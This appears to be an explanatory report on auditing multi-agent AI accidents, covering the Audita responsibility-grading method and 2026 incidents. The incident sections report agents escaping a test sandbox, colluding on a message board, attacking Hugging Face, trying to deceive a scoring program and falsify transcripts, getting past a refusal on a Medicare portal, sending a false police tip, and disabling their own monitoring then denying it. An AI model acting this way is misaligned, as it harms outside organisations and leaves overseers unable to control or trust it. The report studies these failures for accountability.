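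- **An omission:** A sensor reports a worker in the aisle, and a supervising agent that should halt the robot does nothing. Every message in the log may be proper, because the fault lies in a message that nobody sent.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

Audita is a system for recording what agents, robots and people tell one another and for grading their responsibility when something goes wrong. It works in seven steps:

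1. Each agent signs every message it sends. The message lists the hashes of the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it should have, such as a robot moving at a certain speed.
2. A recorder stores the messages with signed delivery receipts. At regular intervals, it seals the latest batch under a Merkle root and publishes the root.
3. After an accident, the operator defines the outcome precisely, for example "a robot came within half a metre of a worker". The software follows the citations back from that event to find the relevant messages.
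4. The software divides the records into three groups. Certified records pass every check, and suspect records fail at least one. Missing records are those that a citation, receipt or seal refers to but nobody can produce.
5. It discards any command whose stated effect never happened or never contributed to the accident. This removes A's halted order in the example of the overtaken cause.
6. It looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages whose removal would have prevented the accident. If an agent had a registered duty to send a message and did not, the omission counts as something the software can change.
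7. It reruns the events with each suspected cause removed, and reports the cause only if the accident becomes sufficiently less likely.

The citations record which earlier messages an agent says it acted on. If a dispatcher passes on a speed order and cites only A, it has stated in a signed message that B's order played no part. An ordinary log would show both orders before the collision, and a reader would have to guess which one the dispatcher had followed.

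Audita then compares each agent's conduct with its registered duties. Its verdict follows the four parts of negligence law: whether the agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether this contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. An agent is culpable only if it both broke a duty and helped cause the outcome. For example, a planner that gave a dangerous order with no effect broke a duty but didn't cause the accident. A verdict that only names one agent can't record this distinction.

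### Why two sufficient commands each get one half

For each cause it finds, Audita calculates

grade = 1 ÷ (|X| + |W|)

X is the smallest set of messages or omissions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. W is a set of other facts that the test must keep as they were for that change to work. |X| and |W| are the numbers of items in each set. An agent's grade is the highest it gets from any cause that includes one of its own messages or omissions.

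In the collision with two sufficient commands, the tests give these results:

| Command cancelled | Does the robot hit the worker? |
|---|---|
| Neither | Yes |
| A's only | Yes |
| B's only | Yes |
| Both | No |

The smallest set that prevents the collision contains both commands, so |X| = 2. The test doesn't need to hold anything else fixed, so |W| = 0. A and B each get 1 ÷ (2 + 0) = 1/2. If three planners had each sent a command that was sufficient on its own, each would get 1/3.

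W matters when cancelling one command would trigger another. Suppose B is a backup that stays silent but would have sent the same order if A had not. If A's order is cancelled, B sends its own and the robot still hits the worker. The test therefore keeps B silent, so cancelling A's order prevents the collision. X contains A's order and W contains B's silence, so A's grade is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), again 1/2. None of Du and Chen's simulated accidents has this structure, so W is always empty in them and the grade is 1 ÷ |X|.

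The grades need not add up to one. Suppose a dispatcher passed both speed orders to the robot. Cancelling only the dispatcher's message would have prevented the collision, so the dispatcher gets a grade of 1. The robot's controller also gets 1 because the collision depended on its carrying out the order. With 1/2 each for A and B, the total is 3. Audita marks the dispatcher and the controller as conduits, meaning they faithfully passed on what they received.

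A grade therefore measures how closely the outcome depended on an agent, unlike the shares of blame that the jury assigned in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal car crash. Dividing compensation in proportion to Audita's grades would make the dispatcher pay twice as much as either planner, even though the dispatcher broke no duty. Du and Chen intend Audita's verdict as evidence for courts and insurers, who would still have to apportion liability.

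Finding the smallest sets takes longer as the number of candidate causes grows. Du and Chen's software took 0.92 seconds for eight candidates and 62 seconds for fourteen, so the time roughly doubled with each extra candidate. At that rate, twenty candidates would take more than an hour.

### How Audita performed in tests

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models solving school maths problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen introduced faults and ran three separate batches of 480 cases each.

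In 138 of the 145 failures reported across these batches, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had followed its rules for combining answers. A label that named only the solver would have left out the aggregator's error.

They then tested Audita on CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents. They based most of the accident types on 42 public records of real accidents. None of those records involved two causes that were each enough to produce the accident, but the researchers included this type because it is a hard case in law and philosophy.

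The table gives the responsibility error, which measures how far a method's reported grades are from the true ones. A perfect score is 0. The CulpaBench figures are averages over five types of accident.

| Method | Maths problems | CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Cancel one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value, an agent's average effect across different groupings | 0.223 | 0.452 |
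| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Full Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

On the maths problems, the full version could look up the correct answers. A version without access to the answers did about as well, at 0.159. This matters because an investigator rarely has the correct answers.

These comparisons favour Audita because the true grades follow its own definition of responsibility. A model that must name one culprit cannot get a perfect score when two agents share the cause. Audita's advantage on the maths problems came from checking each agent against its duties, since without that check it did no better than cancelling one message at a time. When a smaller model with 7 billion parameters ran the maths team, the Shapley method was more accurate, with an error of 0.041 against Audita's 0.111.

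Du and Chen calculated the true grades for CulpaBench with separate software that reran the simulated world without particular commands. Audita's perfect score shows that it applies its definition correctly when its assumptions hold. The score is not evidence that a court would accept the definition, and nobody has yet tested the system on physical robots.

CulpaBench does show that model judges, which are language models that read a log and name a culprit, can blame someone when no agent is responsible. Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents in which an outside event caused the harm and no agent was at fault. Audita blamed nobody in any of them. The model judges named someone in every run, with all three ways of reading the log, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". If a judge always names someone, its accusation is no evidence that anyone was at fault. The main judge was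 Qwen2.5-72B, and newer models might do better.

The judges also performed poorly when an omission caused the failure. In 74 further simulated accidents, a machine started during maintenance and struck a worker because a supervisor had failed to order a halt. Audita identified only the omission as the cause. The judges identified the wrong agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the researchers listed the supervisor as a possible culprit.

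### An innocent agent can be a cause but not culpable

Du and Chen prove several guarantees about what a dishonest agent can do. They assume the attacker has a valid key and may act as maliciously as it likes.

Such an attacker can make an innocent agent an actual cause of an accident. Suppose a malicious controller follows a secret rule. If planner A sends its usual route, the controller orders the robot to drive dangerously and cites A's message. Otherwise, it behaves normally. A sends the route, and the robot hits a worker. The collision would not have happened without A's message, so A correctly gets a grade of 1. All the signatures are valid, and replay confirms the result.

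But the controller cannot make A culpable, because Audita checks for a broken duty only in A's own signed messages and omissions, judged against the messages A had received. Accusations by other agents don't count. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks of this kind and a related one. The innocent agent's causal grade rose to 1 in all 600, but Audita never found the agent culpable.

Audita can also trace the attempt to frame A. It replays the events with the controller following the policy it was supposed to follow, which must be on record. If A's grade falls, the controller's misconduct had raised it. The replay produces a certificate that names and grades the attacker, and others can check the certificate by repeating the replay.

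Deleting records can make Audita's verdict less certain, but it cannot secretly clear a culprit. Suppose someone deletes B's order after the collision that either A's or B's command was enough to cause. The seal still shows that B sent a message, but not what effect the message had. A's grade is 1/2 if B's order was also sufficient and 1 if it was not, so Audita reports a range from 1/2 to 1 and notes that a message from B is missing. In 450 tests with deleted records, the range always included the true grade.

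Forged messages fail verification and do not affect the verdict. When Du and Chen made the same forgeries in an unsigned copy of the record, the verdict blamed an innocent agent in all 450 tests.

Audita cannot catch every agent whose mistake causes harm. A solver can follow all its rules, reason consistently and still give a wrong answer that causes harm. A rule that uses only the record cannot both clear every agent that did its duty and blame every agent whose wrong answer caused harm, because this solver belongs to both groups. The auditor would have to solve the problem itself to recognise the error.

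The protection for innocent agents therefore depends on who writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If the office never registered a duty to compare the quantity with the manager's request, the agent that ordered 400 boxes could be a cause without being culpable. An operator could protect its own agents by giving them very few duties.

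### When the three assumptions fail

The guarantees hold only if investigators can replay events exactly, all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key.

Replaying a run exactly takes more than saving a copy of the agent's files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They then restored a copy of each state and compared how the restored run and the original run continued. The copies matched the originals by hash, but the restored runs differed from the original runs in 9 of 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of 24 when it was 20%.

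The restored copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have wrongly thought the replay was exact. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 restored runs matched the original. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, which would have added another source of variation.

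Audita avoids this problem by fixing the model's weights, software versions and random numbers, and by replaying one run at a time on an otherwise idle server. Running several at once can change the order of calculations and produce slightly different results. Commercial servers usually handle many requests together, so an exact replay of a run from a busy server might fail even with the right model and settings.

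Recording every influence is also difficult because agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. One robot can leave a crate in another's path, and two office agents can edit the same document. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita failed to detect responsibility amounting to 0.157 on their scale. In 1,200 tests, the missing records never led Audita to assign an agent too much responsibility, but they could lead it to miss a real cause. A finding that an agent was not responsible therefore applies only to the recorded evidence. The recorder also has to collect messages independently, because an agent's own log may omit even ordinary ones, as the Hearsay experiment showed.

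Audita may fail to protect an innocent agent whose key is stolen. If a thief signs a dangerous order with planner A's key, Audita treats the order as A's own and may find A culpable. Checking the signature does not reveal the theft, because the signature is valid. Storing keys in hardware and using credentials that expire quickly would reduce the risk, but Du and Chen leave key management to other systems.

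Exact replay is also a problem with closed models that run only on a company's servers, because customers can't copy the weights or control how the servers run them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not get an exact replay on the one hosted service they tried. Audita's alternative is to repeat the events many times both with and without the suspected cause, and compare how often the accident happens.

Chance alone can make the two rates differ, so Audita requires the difference to exceed its chosen margin by

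2 × √(ln(4 ÷ α) ÷ 2n)

where α is the accepted chance of wrongly reporting a cause and n is the number of replays of each version. With α at 5% and 100 replays of each version, this safety allowance is about 30 percentage points. A command that raised the risk of a collision from 50% to 70% would usually go unreported. With 1,000 replays of each version, the allowance falls to about 9 points, but the investigator has to pay for 2,000 runs.

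The result also estimates only whether a command makes an accident more likely when the system runs again, and cannot establish what would have happened in the original run. If the company has changed the model since the accident, the replay may not test the same system. Audita reports how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones, which can reveal such a change but not undo it. Du and Chen used only open models in their experiments, so they have not shown how well the method works on closed ones.

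Most of Audita's method is unusable if an investigator has only an ordinary log, with no signatures and no way to rerun the system. Du and Chen tested a reduced version under these conditions on the original 184 Who&When runs. The reduced version identified the right agent in 41% of runs and the right step in 32%, while model judges given the same logs identified the right agent in 41% to 51%.

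## What the records showed in the AI agent incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to work out from ordinary logs what their agents had done on other organisations' computers. Investigators of real incidents rarely have signed messages or a system they can rerun.

The largest case was the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, escaped their isolated environment, contacted one another and entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, then brought in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

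### Four records of one break-in

| Record | Who wrote it | Contents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | OpenAI's logging system | Each agent's reasoning, commands and results | Gaps, and some false results |
| Message board | The agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | Anyone could post under any name |
| Security alerts | OpenAI's monitoring tools | Unusual activity on its network | No account of what the agents were trying to do |
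| Reconstruction of the attack | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions | None of the agents' private reasoning |

The last figure comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post that summarises Hugging Face's findings. OpenAI held all of the four records except Hugging Face's reconstruction.

The agents kept their message board in an internal software store that OpenAI let them use to install programs. Until early July, many research jobs used the same credential for this store, so it could not show which agent had done what. The agents chose their own names on the board. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent and became confident only after matching messages to transcripts.

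On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages. By the end of that day, 19 had published public keys and the board held 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not which agent held that key. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

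### What OpenAI let METR see

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal research model responsible for most of the activity.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says the removals did not matter to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

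METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR says this concern affected some of its decisions during drafting, but it stands by its findings.

OpenAI's first set of about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was seriously incomplete. METR randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It could find the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

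OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them, and six more only to a particular agent. If agents missing from the transcripts had written 5% of all messages, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding one or fewer of their messages in a sample of 100. METR concluded that it had transcripts from nearly all the agents involved, covering a little over 90% of their activity on the board.

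The board served as a second record because it contained messages whose authors were missing from the transcripts. With only the first 285 transcripts, METR could not have measured how much it was missing.

### How METR counted the agents and inferred their motives

The figure of about 1,200 communicating agents comes from a text search that anyone with the transcripts could repeat. OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location and found 1,196 matches. The internal research model produced 1,074 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, produced 122.

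The figure of about 700 participants in the attack depends more on judgement, and a narrower definition of participation would lower it. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and mark the agents that attacked Hugging Face or did work that clearly supported the attack, such as looking for exposed passwords.

METR had little choice but to use a model to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. But these AI readers made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators to protect other agents.

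METR studied motive using the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July. The model could assign several motives to each agent.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever was available | 44 |
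| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labeled about 60 agents as seeking the scoring program and about 30 as seeking solutions or other attempts. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, and Fortune (2026) also reported that the agents were looking for answers. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent trying to learn how the scoring worked.

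METR's explanation fits the wider record better, since many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible and had spent days trying to deceive the scoring program. The percentages are less reliable, because METR had no time to check the model's classifications carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced it.

The records also point to a fault in the test. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. These are correlations, and OpenAI has not published a rerun without the unsolved tasks, which would test how much those tasks contributed.

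### What METR could not settle

The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they believed the scoring program would read them, but OpenAI did not run such a check. METR found false command results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments. It could not exclude subtler ones, because a successful forgery might leave no trace. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That statement is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

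METR had similar doubts about the board. It saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw them succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access to the store by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy that METR used. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out. An outside checkpoint of the board from 13 July would have exposed any later changes to the messages it covered.

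Some transcripts also had gaps because the agents' computing environments occasionally reset and erased the record of recent activity. METR estimates that the resets erased 3% to 4% of the record of what the agents did after they found the board. METR never learned why many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

The transcripts did not give the time of each action. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An investigator could therefore trust the general sequence of events more than the order of two actions a few seconds apart.

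### How long it took anyone to notice

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store to communicate. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the store offline, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand how important the message board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

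None of the agents warned a person. METR's search found between three and six that considered it, and none that tried.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. ITPro reported days of speculation about the source. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to files containing Hugging Face credentials. When the two companies compared findings the next day, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

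Hugging Face could have traced that server name to OpenAI, but not to a particular agent. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the name.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past a refusal on 18 June and reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI made the discovery during a review of model activity it had started after the Hugging Face break-in.

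The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, but the government learned of the intrusion only from an email OpenAI sent to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. OpenAI said it had spent the month between discovering the intrusion and sending the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. After the email arrived, Services Australia took another five days to tell the national cybersecurity agency.

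In the Philadelphia case, a Claude model trying out tasks on randomly chosen websites sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that Claude sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police then found the tip in their website's records, where it had been since July. The site had marked it as spam.

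The police therefore had an accurate copy of the message but could not have identified the sender from its text. According to the Greek news site Reporter, Claude wrote as if it were a witness and left the name and contact fields blank. If the website that received the message had been able to read an agent ID, the police would have had a company to contact.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives the tip's wording and Claude's instructions, so the company evidently had a record of the run. The instructions, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, barred Claude from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid sending forms. An automatic check of Claude's actions against these instructions might have found no violation.

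| Incident | Days until the developer recognised it | Days until the affected party knew | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | About 2 | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 54 | 84 | OpenAI |
| Philadelphia police | 72 | 81 | Anthropic |

Both counts in the first row start on 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cut the agents off 2 days later, on 13 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, 9 days after the agents entered.

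In the two slower cases, the developers had records of what happened but did not examine them for weeks. Anthropic had the same experience with three other intrusions, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by reviewing its transcripts, and published the review nine days after OpenAI's disclosure as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If each intrusion appeared in one record, someone reading 1,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them, so companies need automatic searches to catch events this rare.

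OpenAI says the monitor it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what to look for. A correct warning also achieves little if the people who receive it let the agents continue, as happened after the June alert.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

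On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI could tell that the denial was false only because it had evidence besides the agent's own account. If the agent had also controlled the only record of changes to the monitoring, OpenAI might not have discovered the falsehood. The agent's intentions matter little here, because monitoring that is switched off misses just as much whether the agent meant well or not. Agents should therefore not have permission to change their own monitoring settings, and a system they cannot edit should record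 every attempt to change them.

The same reasoning applies to the company that runs the agent. OpenAI held the transcripts, the board and the alerts, and decided which of them METR could read. It gave METR much more when METR showed that the first set was incomplete, but it was not obliged to. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigators.

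### What the companies shut off afterwards

Hugging Face could cancel credentials and close its own systems to the agents, but it could not stop them from running. On 13 July, some agents detected that their credentials no longer worked. Others went on to attack OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI did not stop the remaining ExploitGym runs until after the alert of 19 July.

The restrictions that followed ranged from single accounts to a whole family of models.

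| Level | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Accounts | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| One task | Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| One test | OpenAI prevented ExploitGym from running at all |
| A class of tasks | Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations |
| A shared service | OpenAI removed the software store from its research environment |
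| A family of models | OpenAI shut down the internal research model and its relatives |

The narrowest controls interrupt the least work, but they have to detect the problem in time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that Anthropic's classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, because Claude was supposed to be on the internet. Anthropic first stopped the automated process that had produced the tip, then announced the wider suspension on 9 October. The suspension doesn't depend on detecting a bad action, but it stops harmless tests that need live websites.

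OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the agents in the June run would have had to stop unless someone could show that they were harmless. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt tests by type of agent or task, and a way to end a test if nobody answers the alert.

Shutting down the research model required finding every version of it. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with that family of models by 23 July and locked away the weights. On 29 July, it found one more version, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut that down too.

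## Logs as evidence in court in Benavides v. Tesla and New York Times v. OpenAI

METR could read only the records that OpenAI agreed to show it, but in a lawsuit a judge can order a company to hand over its logs and penalise it for losing them. Two American cases show the benefits and drawbacks of this power. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs spent years looking for a crash recording that Tesla said it did not have. In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had asked it to delete.

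### The missing recording of a fatal crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering. He drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

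Electrek (2025), working from the trial transcript, reported that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had combined its sensor video, the messages between its internal computers and its event recorder's readings into a single file. Tesla calls this file a collision snapshot. The car sent it to Tesla's servers, received an automatic confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do after a crash. Data marked for deletion usually stays in place until the computer overwrites it.

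*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) gives the fullest account of the search for this file. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied data from the computer behind the central screen and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The snapshot was on the other computer, the Autopilot control unit. The technician later swore that he never switched on the control unit, but Tesla withdrew his statement after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the visit.

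Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024, the plaintiffs got both computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but this could have started a software update and overwritten the file. The two sides then agreed on terms for examining the unit's contents. In October 2024, a hacker known as greentheonly, who was working for the plaintiffs, found the data within minutes in a forensic copy of the unit's memory. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the upload. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, presented the technical evidence at trial, and the hacker did not testify.

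Tesla then told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. This seems to conflict with testimony from a manager on the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy. David Shoemaker, who manages the team, thought someone had deleted or moved the data by accident but could not explain how, according to a summary by the law firm Singleton. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it.

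### What the snapshot settled

The plaintiffs used the data to make an annotated video of the last moments before the crash. It showed the jury what Autopilot had detected and where it planned to steer.

| Question | Answer from the recovered data | What the jury still had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car detect the SUV? | Yes, about 170 feet away | Whether Autopilot should have warned McGee |
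| Did it detect a person? | Yes, about 116 feet away | Whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time |
| Where did it plan to go? | Through the parked SUV | Whether Tesla should have let Autopilot run on that road |
| Did Tesla receive the file? | Yes, moments after the crash | Whether to believe Tesla's explanation for not producing it |

At 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second, McGee would have had about 1.9 seconds to look up and brake after a warning at 170 feet, and about 1.3 seconds after one at 116 feet. Tesla argued that he would have had plenty of time if he had been watching the road. The car's detections cannot confirm this, because a person might have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road from much farther away.

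Both sides wanted the jury to see the video. Tesla's lawyer called the data "amazingly helpful" because it suggested that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had detected the SUV and given no warning. Fortune (2025) reported at the start of the trial that they also argued Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the large roads it was designed for. This second argument hardly depends on the snapshot, since it would have applied even if the car had detected nothing.

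In August 2025, after deliberating for less than a day, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's part of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so more than four-fifths of the $243 million did not depend on Tesla's share of responsibility. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

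It is uncertain how much the missing file influenced the verdict. In its request for a new trial, Tesla discussed the dispute over the data at length but called it an "irrelevant issue". An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the jury.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the case is now before the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. In September, the plaintiffs told that court that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

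### How a US court admits a machine's record

Before a jury can see a log, the party offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the log genuine. One accepted way to authenticate a machine's output is to describe the process that produced it and show that the process gives accurate results.

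Since 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace a live witness on this point. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, such as server logs. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The signer usually hashes the original and the copy and states that the hashes match. The other side must have notice and a fair chance to object.

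If an examiner had certified a copy of the Autopilot unit's memory in this way in October 2024, the matching hashes would have shown that the copy was identical to the memory on that day. They could not have shown that the memory was unchanged since April 2019, and the unit had spent the five years between in storage and been active at least once. They also could not have shown that the car recorded everything or measured the distances correctly. An examiner could likewise certify a copy of one of aider's falsified logs from the Hearsay experiment, because the hashes would match even though the log is false.

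Whether a log's accuracy matters depends on what a party uses it to prove. The Benavides plaintiffs used the label "pedestrian" to show what Autopilot had detected, which required only that the label be in the file. If they had used it to prove that a person stood 116 feet from the car, the court would have needed to know how often the system mislabels objects or misjudges distances.

A certificate under Rule 902(13) does not settle that question, because it covers only authenticity, and the other side can still argue that the information is unreliable. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) makes this point in explaining a proposed Rule 707. The committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules, worries that a party could avoid the reliability test for expert witnesses by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert. The rule against hearsay probably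 would not prevent this, because it is meant to protect the other side's chance to cross-examine whoever made a statement, and software cannot be cross-examined.

The committee's first draft, published for comment in August 2025, applied to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Most commenters thought that term too broad. The May 2026 redraft keeps the comparison with expert testimony but refers to artificial intelligence rather than machines. A party offering an AI system's conclusion would have to show that the conclusion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and would ordinarily need an expert to do so. A finding by Audita that one agent caused an accident would probably fall under this rule, but a plain list of times and commands probably would not.

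Under the redraft's explanatory note, judges would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. An operator with a well-kept audit trail would therefore find it easier to get its AI evidence admitted. But the committee decided in May not to put the redraft out for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

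On 15 October 2026, the committee heard from outside experts, who struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). They also discussed a draft deepfake rule that would require a party calling an item an AI fabrication to produce evidence of this first. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had dealt with such a challenge. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. For now, courts have to judge AI evidence under the existing rules.

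### The order to keep deleted chats

These rules matter only if the record still exists when the case comes to court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build AI products, and other news organisations joined the litigation. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT can repeat their articles word for word. OpenAI's output logs, which contain users' conversations, could show how often it does so.

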